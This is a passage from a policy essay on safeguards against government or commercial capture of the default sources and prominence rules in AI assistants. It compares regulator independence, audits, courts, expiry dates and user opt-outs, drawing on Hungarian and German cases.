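| Expiry date | Useful if parliament must vote again | Useful, since it reopens the list | Mixed, since it reopens the bargaining |
| Published audits | Reveal abuse but don't stop it | Strong | Strong |
| User override | Limited | Limited | Weak if the company hides the setting |

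Independence depends mostly on who appoints the regulator. Nemeth judged that Hungary's legislation on public media was in line with the European Media Freedom Act but that the media had no actual independence. Radsch and Schiffrin recommend regulators from several parties, and Hungary's new board follows that idea. Dividing the power among several bodies is probably even safer. Germany's culture and media commissioner, Wolfram Weimer, wants prominence rules that apply across platforms and names AI systems among the new "opinion shapers". He cites the state media authorities as a model of supervision without political interference (Brussels Signal's *Big Tech must be held accountable like traditional media*). Some critics question these authorities' independence, but a party would have to gain influence over many of them, whereas Fidesz needed only one regulator.

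Open criteria help most when they measure things that can be counted, as the criteria behind Germany's public value list do. Words like "neutral", "trustworthy" and "social purpose" leave the decision to whoever applies them.

Courts can overturn individual abuses, but often too late. Klubrádió, a Hungarian station critical of the government, lost its Budapest frequency in February 2021, and an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice did not deliver an opinion on the case until April 2025. Mertek Media Monitor and the Rule of Law Lab report that Hungary left most European Court of Human Rights judgments on press freedom unenforced. Because AI assistants' models change every few months, a court would need the power to suspend a duty while it hears the case. The American order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, although a company could still bring a constitutional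 claim.

An expiry date forces someone to defend a rule again. OMB's guidance lapses in December 2027, but the agency's director can extend it alone, so the date offers little protection. The GSA clause has no end date and stays in force until the agency withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation. A prominence duty on assistants should lapse after two or three years unless parliament renews it, ideally with some opposition votes.

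Audits work best against companies and incumbents, who can lose money or privileges when the results are bad. A determined government can ignore them. In 2025 the European Commission recorded "no progress" in Hungary on the independence of the media regulator, on public media or on state advertising, and the situation changed only after an election. Audits also need to be done by outsiders. Hickok (2026) criticises the American guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

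Most people keep defaults, so a captured default would still reach most users even if they could switch it off. The Council of Europe would let both users and publishers opt out, and it wants companies to report how many users do. A sudden rise in that number might be the earliest public sign that people no longer trust the list.

A combination of safeguards is much stronger than any one alone, because each fails for a different reason. But none works well for framing, because courts and auditors need a standard to apply, and if that standard is "neutral", they have to make the same political judgement as the official they are checking.

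### Commercial defaults

Supporters of regulation can answer that private interests have already captured the defaults, and that refusing to regulate only protects this capture. The Council of Europe observes that platforms often prioritise content for purely commercial reasons, and says in a separate text that their business models seem to encourage sensational and misleading material. AI companies choose the search partners, sign the licences and write the rules on contested subjects. They are unelected, and citizens can't appeal against their choices.

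This is a good argument against treating today's defaults as neutral, but a weaker one for an official list. Competition restrains a company's slant at least somewhat, whereas a government can use a law to slant every competitor's answers at once. Even without a law, governments can press a company privately.

The argument supports duties that restrain both companies and governments. A law could ban undisclosed deals that favour a publisher, and require assistants to label paid placement and show their sources. It could also make companies publish every request from an official to change how an assistant treats a subject or a source. A captured regulator could still enforce these duties selectively, but it couldn't use them to order an assistant to promote a loyal broadcaster.
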